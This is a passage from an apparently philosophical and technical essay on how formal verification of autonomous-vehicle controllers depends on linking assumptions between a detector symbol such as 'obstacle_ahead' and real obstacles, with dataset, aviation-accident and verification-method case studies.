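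The instructions are less helpful for a plastic bag. Cityscapes has a class called "dynamic" for movable objects that fit no other class and "might not be in the same position in the next day/hour/minute". Its examples include luggage, animals, chairs and movable trash bins but not plastic bags, though a drifting bag clearly fits the definition.

However, "dynamic" belongs to a group of classes called "void", which Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* excludes from every evaluation. Cordts and colleagues also ignored void pixels when training their own networks, so those pixels had no effect on the weights. Under these rules, a bag, suitcase or chair in the middle of the lane is neither an obstacle nor clear road.

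Cityscapes treats shadows differently. It has no class for them, so a shadow on the road is labeled as road, and a network that classifies it as a car is corrected. A network trained this way would learn something about shadows but nothing about bags. This would fit the imaginary detector, which ignores most shadows but hardly any bags.

nuScenes has separate classes for "debris" and for "pushable pullable" objects. According to *data card nuScenes*, debris accounts for 3,016 boxes, or 0.26 per cent of the total, compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians. But *nuScenes* (2020) lists both classes as void for its detection and tracking tasks. If an annotator labels a bag as debris, the bag gets a box, but finding it is no part of the standard task. A team that wanted an obstacle detector could put the debris boxes back in, and those bags would then count as obstacles.

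Other researchers do count bags as hazards. *HazardNet* (2023) describes a test in which researchers placed 30 kinds of debris on private roads, including trash bags, stuffed animals and folded cardboard boxes, and drove towards them from about 200 metres away. A network that reported a trash bag in this test would be right, but the maker of the imaginary detector would count a report of an empty bag as a false alarm.

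### Obstacle to what?

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) notes that road debris has no single definition, so these differences are not simply carelessness. The report uses the term for any object on a roadway that does not belong there. That includes an empty bag but not a car waiting at a red light, even though the car is the one a driver must not hit.

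Whether something is an obstacle depends on the vehicle. A lorry can roll over a branch that would throw a motorcyclist. It depends on speed too, since a car can creep over a kerb that would wreck its wheels at 80 kilometres per hour. As with the hedgehog, it also depends on what people want, since a street sweeper's driver looks for the rubbish that other drivers ignore.

The label "litter" is no better. *pLitterStreet* (2024) describes a dataset for finding plastic waste, whose annotators had to check that an object was not "in function nor kept there for a purpose". So a bag full of someone's shopping is not litter until its owner throws it away, and no camera could detect that difference from the bag alone. The researchers also changed their categories as they worked, starting with a single class, "plastic", because they knew of no standard way to classify plastic litter, and later adding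 face masks, piles and trash bins.

"Obstacle" is also vague. An empty bag is not an obstacle and a bag of bricks is, but it is unclear whether a bag holding a shoe is one, or a bag holding two shoes and a book. The word's ordinary meaning doesn't fix the point at which a car should brake. The annotators of *InfraParis* (2023), a dataset of street images from the Paris region, had instructions to mark uncertain cases "unlabeled" and keep a record of new kinds of object. But a detector on the road has to set its symbol to true or false, even in uncertain cases.

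### Tying a term to the road

Software engineers have a method for recording such decisions. Michael Jackson, a specialist in requirements engineering (the work of stating what a system must achieve), calls the result a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognizing what it stands for. He distinguishes this from a definition, which explains one term using others. If every term had only a definition, nothing in the document would connect its terms to the world.

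A designation for the example might read:

Obstacle(*s*) is roughly equivalent to the claim that, in situation *s*, there is an object in the car's lane that the car could not drive over or through at its present speed without damage or injury.

The sign ≈ connects the rule on the left to the term on the right. This rule excludes shadows and empty bags, includes crates, and makes the dependence on vehicle and speed explicit. A second designation covers the software:

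*In situation s, the software sets "obstacle_ahead" to true* ≈ Token(*s*).

When the makers stipulate the symbol's content, they specify that a token is correct if and only if Obstacle(*s*) holds. Whether Token(*s*) and Obstacle(*s*) actually agree is a separate empirical question, and in the example they disagree in 219 of the 10,000 situations. Anyone proving a claim about obstacles would have to state what they assume about this agreement.

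The rule is hard to apply, because an annotator looking at a photograph cannot tell whether the bag contains bricks. The engineers could instead define an obstacle as any object more than 15 centimetres high. Annotators could apply this definition more consistently, but it would count the empty bag as an obstacle. So the engineers have to choose between a rule that captures what they care about and one that annotators can check from a photograph.

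*ROAD-R* (2022) uses something close to this method. It describes each of 41 road-scene labels in plain language ("large vehicle" means a vehicle larger than a van), then states 243 logical requirements in terms of those labels. The descriptions serve as designations. The requirements only restrict which labels can occur together, so a network could satisfy all 243 and still mislabel what is on the street.

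### Correct by whose count, and how often?

Stipulating what an engineered symbol means settles what would count as an error, and that is enough to answer the disjunction problem for that symbol. But it gives no reason to think errors are rare. Suppose we replace the network with a random-number generator that sets "obstacle_ahead" in 11.79 per cent of situations, as often as the detector does. The engineers can give its output the same meaning, but on average about 1,061 of its 1,179 tokens would be false, and it would miss about 882 of the 1,000 obstacles.

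Dennett might deny that such a device was an obstacle detector, since it isn't good at detecting anything. But even his test requires only that the device work well enough for its use to make sense. American vending machines were useful even though they accepted slugs, while a braking system has to meet a much higher standard.

Dretske's 1981 theory required a probability of 1, so anyone who established a symbol's content had also established its reliability. Engineers who choose the content freely lose that guarantee. They still need the figures for covariation, but only to find out how often the symbol is right.

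Those figures are only as reliable as the maker's stipulation of what the symbol means. A maker that received complaints about needless braking could declare that "obstacle_ahead" had always meant "obstacle, shadow or bag". This would remove all 199 false alarms from its records without changing how the cars brake.

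## What does a proof that uses the symbol establish?

A maker that redefines "obstacle_ahead" does not have to redo any proofs about the controller, because those proofs never depended on what the symbol meant. Suppose a simple controller brakes exactly when the symbol is true. Engineers can prove two properties of it:

- The must-brake property: whenever "obstacle_ahead" is true, the controller brakes.
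- The may-brake property: the controller brakes only if "obstacle_ahead" is true.

A prover, a program that finds or checks mathematical proofs, has to check only two cases. The controller brakes if the symbol is true and does not brake if it is false. Both properties hold in both cases. A proof about a real controller would also have to account for speeds and delays, but it would use the symbol in the same way.

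The prover treats "obstacle_ahead" as an uninterpreted variable, assuming only that it is either true or false. If engineers renamed the variable "x7", every step of the proof would still work. The theorem would also still hold if they connected the variable to a detector of clear roads, although the car would then brake on empty roads and drive into crates. Changing the detector's threshold would not affect the proof either, even if it greatly changed the detector's errors.

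### From the symbol to obstacles

Passengers want to know what the car does about obstacles. To turn either property into a claim about obstacles, we need a linking assumption, a premise that connects the symbol to the state of the world. For the must-brake property, the argument is:

1. Whenever there is an obstacle, the symbol is true (linking assumption).
2. Whenever the symbol is true, the car brakes (proved, if the brakes obey the controller).
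3. Therefore, whenever there is an obstacle, the car brakes.

The linking assumption here is that the detector has no misses. False alarms make no difference, because the conclusion concerns only situations with an obstacle. For the may-brake property, the argument runs the other way:

1. The car brakes only if the symbol is true (proved, if nothing else applies the brakes).
2. The symbol is true only if there is an obstacle (linking assumption).
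3. Therefore, the car brakes only if there is an obstacle.

This time the detector must have no false alarms, and misses make no difference.

The proofs contain no mistake, but both linking assumptions are false of the imaginary detector. The car fails to brake for 20 of the 1,000 obstacles, and 199 of the 1,179 times it brakes, there is no obstacle. This controller brakes on every token and at no other time, so its failures match the detector's errors one for one. A controller that also braked in response to a separate radar signal might stop for some of the 20 missed obstacles, but it would no longer have the may-brake property.

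### A rule for finding the linking assumption

Properties of real controllers are longer than these two, and it is easy to pick the wrong linking assumption for them. A general rule from logic helps. It is based on the number of negations that apply to each occurrence of the symbol in a formula. Being in the if-part of a conditional counts as one negation, because "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B".

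If the count is even, the symbol is in a positive position, and replacing it with "there is an obstacle" is safe if every token occurs with an obstacle, meaning the detector has no false alarms. If the count is odd, the symbol is in a negative position, and the replacement is safe if every obstacle produces a token, meaning the detector has no misses. A formula with the symbol in both kinds of position needs both assumptions. Words such as "always" and "eventually" don't affect the count, as long as the linking assumption holds at all the times in question.

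| Proved property | Negations | Linking assumption |
|---|---|---|
| If the symbol is true, brake | 1 | No misses |
| Brake only if the symbol is true | 0 | No false alarms |
| Speed up only if the symbol is false | 1 | No misses |
| If the symbol is false, leave the brakes off | 2 | No false alarms |
| Brake if and only if the symbol is true | 1 and 0 | Neither misses nor false alarms |

The phrase "only if" is therefore not a reliable sign of whether false alarms or misses undermine a rule. The rules for braking and speeding up both use the phrase, but a different kind of error undermines each.

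### Reading the symbol as "obstacle or shadow or bag"

The linking assumptions may fail only because we have given the symbol the wrong content. If it means "obstacle or shadow or bag", it has no false tokens, and we might be able to read the theorem as a true claim about that wider category. The table compares several readings. A reading covers a situation if its content is true there.

| Content | Situations covered | Covered situations without braking | Brakings outside the content |
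|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle of a kind the detector catches | 980 | 0 | 199 |
| Obstacle | 1,000 | 20 | 199 |
| Obstacle or bag | 1,100 | 21 | 100 |
| Obstacle, shadow or bag | 3,100 | 1,921 | 0 |
| Whatever sets the symbol | 1,179 | 0 | 0 |

With the full disjunction, "the car brakes only if there is an obstacle, shadow or bag" is true of all 1,179 brakings. But "whenever there is an obstacle, shadow or bag, the car brakes" is false in 1,921 of 3,100 situations, or 62 per cent. The exceptions are the 1,900 shadows, 20 obstacles and one bag that leave the symbol off.

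Widening the content can only reduce how often the car brakes in situations it doesn't cover, and increase how often the car fails to brake in situations it does. Narrowing it has the opposite effects. "Obstacle or bag" is a fairly good compromise by this count, with 121 exceptions compared with 219 for "obstacle". However, the must-brake property would then also require braking for empty bags, which nobody wanted, and the car still misses the same 20 obstacles.

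To remove every exception, we would have to include in the symbol's content only those shadows and bags that set it, and exclude the 20 missed obstacles. Any content that makes both claims true has to fit the tokens exactly, as "whatever sets the symbol" does. The claims then mean only that the car brakes when something makes it brake, and only then, which is true however many pedestrians the car hits.

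### Why needless braking is dangerous

The may-brake claim is needed as well as the must-brake claim, even if stopping for a shadow is at worst annoying. A car that brakes all the time satisfies the must-brake claim, but it can't take anyone anywhere.

Needless braking can also cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), 30 metres apart. The front car brakes to a stop, and the driver behind starts braking just as hard 1.5 seconds later. The rear car travels 45 metres during that delay, more than the gap, so it hits the front car. Braking for a crate carries a similar risk, but unlike braking for a shadow, it can prevent a collision with the object ahead, and the driver behind may have seen the crate too. The reports behind Hyundai's recall for early braking included four cars struck from behind.

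False alarms can also make it harder to satisfy the must-brake claim. Uber's engineers added a one-second pause before emergency braking because they expected false alarms, and the pause also applied when the hazard was real.

### Requirements and the machine

Software engineers knew about this gap between a program's variables and the world long before neural networks drove cars. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a general account of it in the 1990s. They distinguished the machine, the computer system being built, from the environment, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as the part of the real world relevant to the project. A requirement is a statement about the environment. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements, rather than just the most important thing. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research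 review, still cites the pair on the need for precise terms.

The must-brake and may-brake properties belong to a narrow class of requirements called specifications. These are statements about variables at the boundary between the machine and the environment, and the machine must be able to satisfy them alone. Most requirements, such as braking for every obstacle, also depend on things outside the machine. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the relation between a specification and a wider requirement as

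{specification, assumptions, domain properties} ⊨ requirement

The sign ⊨ means that the requirement is true whenever everything in the braces is true. Domain properties, such as objects casting shadows in sunshine, hold whatever the engineers do. Assumptions include what van Lamsweerde calls expectations, which are demands on people or devices that the machine cannot enforce. "The detector has no misses" is an expectation, so a proof about the controller can use it but cannot make it true.

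The premises also have to be consistent. Suppose engineers record that shadows sometimes set the symbol on an empty road, and then assume that the symbol is true only if there is an obstacle. Those premises contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the argument for the may-brake claim would be valid but worthless.

Van Lamsweerde illustrates the scheme with an electronic handbrake that must release when the car's motor speeds up. The software reads one variable for the motor and sets another for the brake, and engineers assume that each variable matches the thing it stands for. Under the rule about positions, they need each match to hold in only one direction. The motor variable must register every case in which the motor speeds up, and the brake must release whenever the software sets the brake variable to release.

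The handbrake is meant to release when the driver wants to start. This requires two more assumptions, that the motor speeds up exactly when the driver presses the accelerator and that the driver presses it exactly when wanting to start. But on a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the motor, so the handbrake may release while the driver is still waiting.

This is a version of the disjunction problem in which the sensor reading is correct. The motor is speeding up, but its acceleration covaries with "the driver wants to start or the air conditioning has come on". Van Lamsweerde suggests ignoring the motor's speed while the air conditioning is running, or giving the driver a dedicated button. Someone who checked only that the software met its specification would not have thought of either change.

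### The landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing a pilot and a passenger. An A320 slows down after landing by braking its wheels, directing engine thrust forwards and raising its ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Some of these devices are dangerous in the air. The encyclopedia article *Thrust reversal* notes that unintended use of reverse thrust in flight has caused fatal accidents. The aircraft's software therefore kept the spoilers and reversers locked until signals from the landing gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

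The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions. The spoilers could extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both main gears were turning at more than 72 knots (133 kilometres per hour). The reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override these locks.

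The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The pilots mistakenly thought both gears were on the ground and tried to brake. The spoilers and reversers did not start to work until the left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

Let "on_ground" be a symbol that is true when the conditions for the spoilers hold. The lock guarantees that the spoilers extend only if "on_ground" is true. To conclude that they extend only when the aircraft is on the ground, we must also assume that there are no false alarms, which strict conditions make rare. But the pilots needed the spoilers to extend whenever the aircraft was on the runway, which requires that there be no misses. Whether the nine seconds count as a miss depends on the symbol's content. The symbol was wrongly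 off if it meant "the aircraft has touched down", but it was correct if it meant "both main landing gears are carrying weight", in which case the pilots needed a different signal.

Van Lamsweerde suggests that the accident may have resulted from a false domain property, that the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. The property fails when an aircraft aquaplanes, because its tyres slide over a layer of water. This explanation fits the delay in the wheel brakes better than the delay in the reversers, which did not depend on wheel speed.

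The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996), in *The X-31 and A320 Warsaw Crashes*, reports a suggestion that engineers could have reduced the load needed to close the landing gear switches. Like lowering a detector's threshold, this would presumably have reduced misses and increased false alarms.

The accident had causes besides the locks. The commission named the crew's decisions after a warning of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) as the main cause, and the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. The crew had continued the landing with a tailwind well above the limit of 10 knots. Ladkin also describes an analysis by Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, which suggests that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even without aquaplaning. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) concluded that the commission's findings omit some fundamental causes that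 appear elsewhere in its report.

### The moon over Greenland

A false alarm in 1960 shows the same gap in a system where the consequences could have been far worse. On 5 October, the US early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. People at a hastily convened conference judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

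In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But people write the program and the specification in terms of the same simplified model of the world, and if they have left the moon out of that model, the proof will not reveal the omission. Smith therefore prefers to call the result "relative consistency".

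Even a specification with no model of the outside world can fail to capture what its author wants. In one of Smith's examples, a program has to split a number *C* into two factors, and the specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A program that always returns 1 and *C* satisfies this. If the author then rules out 1, the program could return −1 and −*C*.

Smith's deeper complaint is that proofs do not address how the model relates to the world, and that "we have no theory" of this relation. Informational semantics is an attempt at part of such a theory, an explanation of what a symbol is about. But we could have a complete theory of content and still not know how often the detector is right.

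Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith goes too far. Ladkin agrees that a proof does not guarantee that a program does what people intended, and says that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this. But a specification need not describe a simplified copy of the world. When we count five oranges in a bowl, we leave out their colour and size, but the count is still exactly right. Ladkin concludes that engineers can fully verify some systems, such as those that perform purely mathematical calculations. These clearly do not include systems that have to recognize obstacles.

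For other systems, Ladkin recommends writing the doubtful premise into the specification. If P is the behaviour that engineers want, they can prove "either the hardware has failed or P". If P then fails to occur, they know to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. For the car, the corresponding statement would be "either the detector has missed an obstacle or the car brakes for every obstacle".

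This statement is about obstacles, and engineers can prove it for the simple controller if the brakes work. It would help investigators after a crash by directing them to the detector. But it is equally true of a car whose symbol comes from a random-number generator, because that car misses most obstacles and so satisfies the first half of the statement.

Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, has since made much the same point as Smith. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

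### Proving what a system does given its beliefs

Some researchers respond to this gap by making claims only about the machine's side of it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, study rational agents, programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, goals and plans. They aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option that it believes to be unsafe, not that nothing bad will ever happen.

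One of their scenarios has robots searching collapsed buildings for survivors. A property that engineers might want to prove is

**B** found_human → ◇(**B** is_free ∨ **I** make_free)

Here **B** means "the robot believes", **I** means "the robot intends", ∨ means "or", and ◇ means "at some future time". The formula means that if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, it will eventually either believe that the human is free or intend to free them. The robot "believes" a statement, in the technical sense used here, if the statement follows from the robot's stored data by the rules of its programming language. Engineers can check this without a theory of content, and they could rename "found_human" as "x7" without affecting the proof.

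Dennis and colleagues check such properties with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system. They work out what inputs the agent could receive, then test all combinations. The result therefore holds for any sensor output. To draw conclusions about the world, engineers can afterwards add their assumptions about it as separate logical statements.

The main advantage of this approach is that it makes the limits of the proof explicit. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects". They argue that a proof based on a detailed model of the world depends on assumptions in that model that users, and even the modellers, may not notice. In their terms, the must-brake property becomes "whenever the car believes there is an obstacle, it brakes". The theorem is the same, but a reader is much less likely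 to mistake it for a guarantee about obstacles. The approach also suits the question of whether an automated system would make the same decisions as a human operator with the same information.

The rule about positions shows that a proof of the rescue formula establishes nothing about trapped people without further assumptions. Because "**B** found_human" is in a negative position, we must assume that the robot always recognizes a trapped human it has reached. Because "**B** is_free" is in a positive position, we must assume that the robot never believes that a trapped person is free. We must also assume that its attempts to free people succeed. Without these assumptions, a robot whose broken camera never reports a human satisfies the formula but rescues nobody. Similarly, if engineers raised a car's detection threshold until it never believed there was an obstacle, the car would still satisfy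 a requirement to brake whenever it believed there was one.

This division of labour makes sense if someone else establishes the missing assumptions. Dennis and colleagues note that in many of their cases engineers already trust the control system and mainly want to check the decisions. That trust is harder to extend to a detector known to make both kinds of error.

Engineers can try to bring the linking assumption inside the proof by modelling the world as well as the beliefs. The specification language that Dennis and colleagues use has an operator for what is true in the agent's surroundings, but for the model checker those surroundings are another program, such as a simulation. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, also separates a model of the ground truth from a model of the system's beliefs, and points out that the system has no access to the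 ground truth. With both models, engineers can state that a car believes there is an obstacle whenever there is one, and test that claim. But the obstacles in the test belong to the designers' model, so a proof that the beliefs fit them would again show that two models are consistent. Rakow accepts that no world model will match reality.

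## How do verification methods tie the symbol to the world?

Besides modelling the world, engineers can support a linking assumption with a second neural network, a table of measured error rates, a bound on the detector's error, or a set of answers that includes the true one with a stated probability. Each method depends on some source to determine what counts as an obstacle.

### A second network as the definition

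Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a stop sign. If engineers could do that, they could program a detector directly and would not need machine learning. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose using a second network in place of the missing definition. Let *f* be a network that controls a car from camera images, and let *g* be a specification network, which engineers train only to recognize stop signs. The requirement that the car slow down for stop signs then becomes

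if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate"

for every image *x*.

To prove this, a program turns each unit of both networks into an equation that relates its output to its inputs. It then searches for an image for which *g* outputs "yes" and *f* outputs anything but "decelerate". If the program shows that no such image exists, the requirement holds for every possible image, not just those in a test set.

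Xie and colleagues tested a simpler requirement, that *f* assigns an image to a class whenever *g* does. For ten classes of German traffic signs, with five pairs of networks per class, the program proved it every time. For handwritten digits, it ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples in all the others. Xie and colleagues believe the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images had only 16 × 16 pixels. The requirement holds trivially if *g* never outputs "yes", so a proof is informative only if there is separate evidence that *g* recognizes the signs.

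These proofs use the output of *g* to define which class an image belongs to. People's labels were used to train *g*, but they don't appear in the theorem, and within the theorem *g* cannot be wrong. "Stop sign" means whatever makes *g* output "yes", which is the crude causal theory applied to *g*.

Suppose *f* is the imaginary detector, and engineers train *g* on the same images. Both networks respond to the same 100 shadows and 99 bags and miss the same 20 obstacles. The claim that "obstacle_ahead" is true exactly when *g* reports an obstacle then holds in all 10,000 situations. If the networks also agree on every other image, the proof will succeed, and none of the detector's 219 errors will be a counterexample.

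Xie and colleagues warn against such systematic errors. They say it is crucial to train *g* on a different dataset from *f*, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. The table shows the most this could help. It assumes that *g* has the same error rates as the detector, but that the two networks make mistakes independently within each kind of situation.

| Detector's errors | Number | Exposed by disagreement with *g* | Still hidden |
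|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | 20 | About 20 | About 0 |
| False alarms from shadows | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| False alarms from bags | 99 | 1 | 98 |

Separate training exposes nearly all the misses and most of the false alarms from shadows. It exposes almost none of the false alarms from bags, because each network responds to nearly all bags. The networks would also disagree in about 116 situations where *g* was wrong and the detector was right. Someone would have to look at each disagreement and decide which network was wrong, because the networks' outputs don't show this.

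A different dataset also won't help if its makers treated bags the same way. Cityscapes and nuScenes both leave loose debris out of their standard scoring, so networks trained on them might share a weakness with bags. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could provide reference networks. That would settle which definition applies, but a car could then pass by making the same mistakes as the reference network.

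Xie and colleagues also use specification networks to restrict a proof to realistic images. One such network is an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the proof can exclude images with a large reconstruction error. Without this restriction, the counterexamples they found for handwritten digits looked nothing like digits and were often random noise. But if the autoencoder's training images contained no shadows, the proof might also exclude roads with shadows.

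### Requirements in everyday words

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let engineers write requirements using ordinary words. One example in their language, Con_spec, is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears

The requirement is that if the network classifies an image as a truck, wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. Whether a network satisfies this requirement also depends on the choice of scope (the set of images the requirement covers) and concept map (which assigns each word a function that scores images). Mangal and colleagues describe their verification as "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that this map provides.

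Mangal and colleagues build the map from CLIP, a model that learned from images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and gives similar embeddings to pictures and captions that belong together. To represent "metallic", they average the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". An image's score for "metallic" is the cosine of the angle between this average and the image's own embedding. A simple formula converts the tested network's own embeddings into CLIP's. The proof can then deal only with embeddings and the network's last layers, which makes it much faster.

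Mangal and colleagues wrote 522 comparisons for ten image classes and measured how often each held on test photographs. The rates were consistently high for trucks, except in comparisons involving the concept "text", and results for the other classes were similar. This is good evidence that the map matches people's judgments about typical photographs.

One of their failures resembles the shared confusion between *f* and *g*. The network under test classified a photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified the photograph itself correctly. But when the researchers converted the network's embedding of the photograph into CLIP's form, the result was "ship", so the conversion had preserved the mistake. A requirement that compares a network's output with concepts read from its own embedding may therefore miss errors already in that embedding.

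If engineers stated road requirements over learned embeddings, the meaning of a predicate such as "obstacle" would also be unclear. In Mangal and colleagues' system, it would depend partly on how captions covary with pictures. It would also depend on which other concepts are listed, because Con_spec counts an image as containing a concept only if that concept scores higher than the others on the list. If the list is "obstacle", "tree" and "sky", a drifting bag may count as an obstacle. If engineers add "litter", the bag may stop counting as one, though neither the image nor the network has changed. Similarly, in Rupert's theory, adding a "road_clear" symbol changed what "obstacle_ahead" referred to.

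### From a table of errors to a probability

Badithela and colleagues accept that the detector makes mistakes and calculate how often the car will meet its requirements despite them. They start from a confusion matrix, a table showing the share of examples from each true class that receive each label. In their example matrix, a pedestrian gets the label "pedestrian" 10 times in 15, "other object" twice and "empty" three times.

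The controller's response to each label is fixed, so the matrix gives the probability of each move the car can make. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a sequence of moves gives the probability of that sequence, and adding the probabilities of all the sequences that meet a requirement gives the probability that the car meets it. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what always or eventually happens, and a standard program calculates the probability.

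In the simplest case, a car that moves at most one cell of road per step passes a harmless object on the pavement. The car should not stop, and it will stop only if the detector labels the object "pedestrian", which happens with probability 2/15. The requirement therefore holds with probability 13/15, or about 0.87.

A car approaching a pedestrian at ten cells per step is much less likely to stop in time, because it can reduce its speed by only one cell per step. It needs nine labels in a row that slow it down, either "pedestrian" or "other object", and then a correct "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09.

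The same method works for the imaginary detector. Suppose the car receives two readings of "obstacle_ahead" before deciding whether to brake. One controller brakes if either reading is true, and another brakes only if both are. For a shadow, the probability that both readings are true is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The probability that only the first is true is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the probability that only the second is true is the same. The first controller brakes in all three cases, so its probability of braking is 0.0975.

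| What the situation holds | Token on one reading | Brakes if either is true | Brakes only if both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle | 0.98 | 0.9996 | 0.9604 |
| Only a shadow | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0025 |
| Only a drifting bag | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.9801 |

Requiring two true readings almost eliminates braking for shadows, but it raises the rate of failure to brake for obstacles from 2 to about 4 per cent. It makes little difference to braking for bags.

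These figures are correct only if the errors in the two readings are independent, which Badithela and colleagues also assume when they multiply probabilities. If the 20 missed obstacles are all low and grey, a second reading a moment later will probably miss them too. The first controller would then fail to brake for 2 per cent of obstacles, 50 times the calculated rate of 0.04 per cent.

A confusion matrix gets its true classes from the labels in the evaluation data, so the disjunction problem returns in the choice of labels. Suppose engineers use only two classes, "obstacle" and "no obstacle". If annotators label bags "no obstacle", the symbol is true in 199 of 9,000 such situations, and the first controller has a calculated 4.4 per cent chance of braking needlessly. If they label bags "obstacle", the symbol is true in 100 of the remaining 8,900 situations, and the chance falls to 2.2 per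 cent, even though the car brakes in the same places.

Grouping situations also affects the result. If engineers keep bags, shadows and clear roads as separate classes but still count braking for bags as needless, the chance is 3.3 per cent instead of 4.4. A bag that sets the symbol once will nearly always do so again, so a second false reading is much more likely after a first one, but the two-class matrix treats it as no more likely.

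### Bounding the gap between estimate and truth

Many perception networks estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the car in front. A perception contract specifies how far such an estimate may be from the truth. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function *M* that assigns to each true state *x* a set of allowed estimates, *M*(*x*). Let *R* be a set of safe states in which a good controller can always keep the car. The contract has to meet two conditions:

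- Conformance: whenever the state *x* is in *R*, the network's estimate is in *M*(*x*), in all the environments considered.
- Correctness: if the state is in *R* and the controller receives any estimate in *M*(*x*), the next state is also in *R*.

Together, these conditions guarantee that a car that starts in *R* stays there. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and the equations of motion, but they can only check conformance, the linking assumption, against data.

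A moving car's controller has only an estimate of the car's true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. The inverse contract lists the true states that could have produced a given estimate. For example, if the estimated distance is 40 metres, the true distance might be anywhere from 32 to 45 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 32 metres, the riskiest possibility.

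Miao and colleagues trained another network to produce these lists, using about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested cars that had to follow another vehicle and keep to their lane, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe when the controller received the true state, but only 9 were safe when it received the perception networks' estimates. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the time to finish by an average of 2.8 per cent.

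In the 12 remaining runs, the true state was sometimes missing from the list, so conformance had failed. On separate test data, the list included the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore explains the failures, but it does not predict how often they would occur on a real road.

In this experiment, the true distances came from the simulator, which records where every vehicle is. The perception network estimates the distance to the leading vehicle, "provided there is one". If a shadow triggers the vehicle detector on an empty road, there is no true distance to compare with the estimate. The contract limits errors in the estimated distance on the assumption that there is a vehicle.

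If we write the contract for a true-or-false symbol instead, the disjunction appears explicitly. For the imaginary detector to conform in every situation, the contract must allow both values for obstacles, shadows and bags, and only "false" for a clear road. The inverse contract then assigns "obstacle, shadow or bag" to a true symbol, as Dretske's rule did, and all four kinds of situation to a false symbol. A controller that acts on the riskiest possibility would therefore treat every reading as an obstacle and never let the car move.

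Engineers could avoid this with a contract that allows only "true" when there is an obstacle. The output "false" would then rule out an obstacle, and the car could drive. The detector would conform to this contract in 9,980 of the 10,000 situations (99.8 per cent). In the other 20, it misses an obstacle, so the guarantee would fail when passengers need it.

In *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, Du, Kim and Lyu (2026) apply inverse contracts to obstacles themselves. A perception module picks out the points from the robot's depth camera that it classifies as parts of obstacles. Another network draws several ellipses on a map of the floor, which together should contain the real obstacles, and the robot plans a path around them. Training rewards this network for covering true obstacle points and penalizes it for covering floor known to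 be free.

Across four kinds of simulated room, the ellipses contained an average of 99.3 to 99.9 per cent of the true obstacle points. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 88 per cent of 50 trials with a sofa and a chair, and in 90 per cent of 50 trials with two sofas. Simpler versions with one or two ellipses succeeded in 70 to 86 per cent of trials. The failures include trials in which the robot ran out of time, as well as collisions.

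A network can easily cover obstacles if it is allowed to cover everything else too. When Du and colleagues removed the penalty for covering free floor, the ellipses contained all the obstacle points but took up about ten times the area. Similarly, a car can satisfy the must-brake claim by braking all the time.

The simulator also supplied the true obstacle points and the free floor. The only obstacles were chairs and sofas, so in these trials "obstacle" and "furniture" applied to the same things. If the researchers added a plastic bag to the room, they would have to set the simulator to list the floor beneath it as either occupied or free, and the network would learn whichever label they chose.

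### Sets that include the truth

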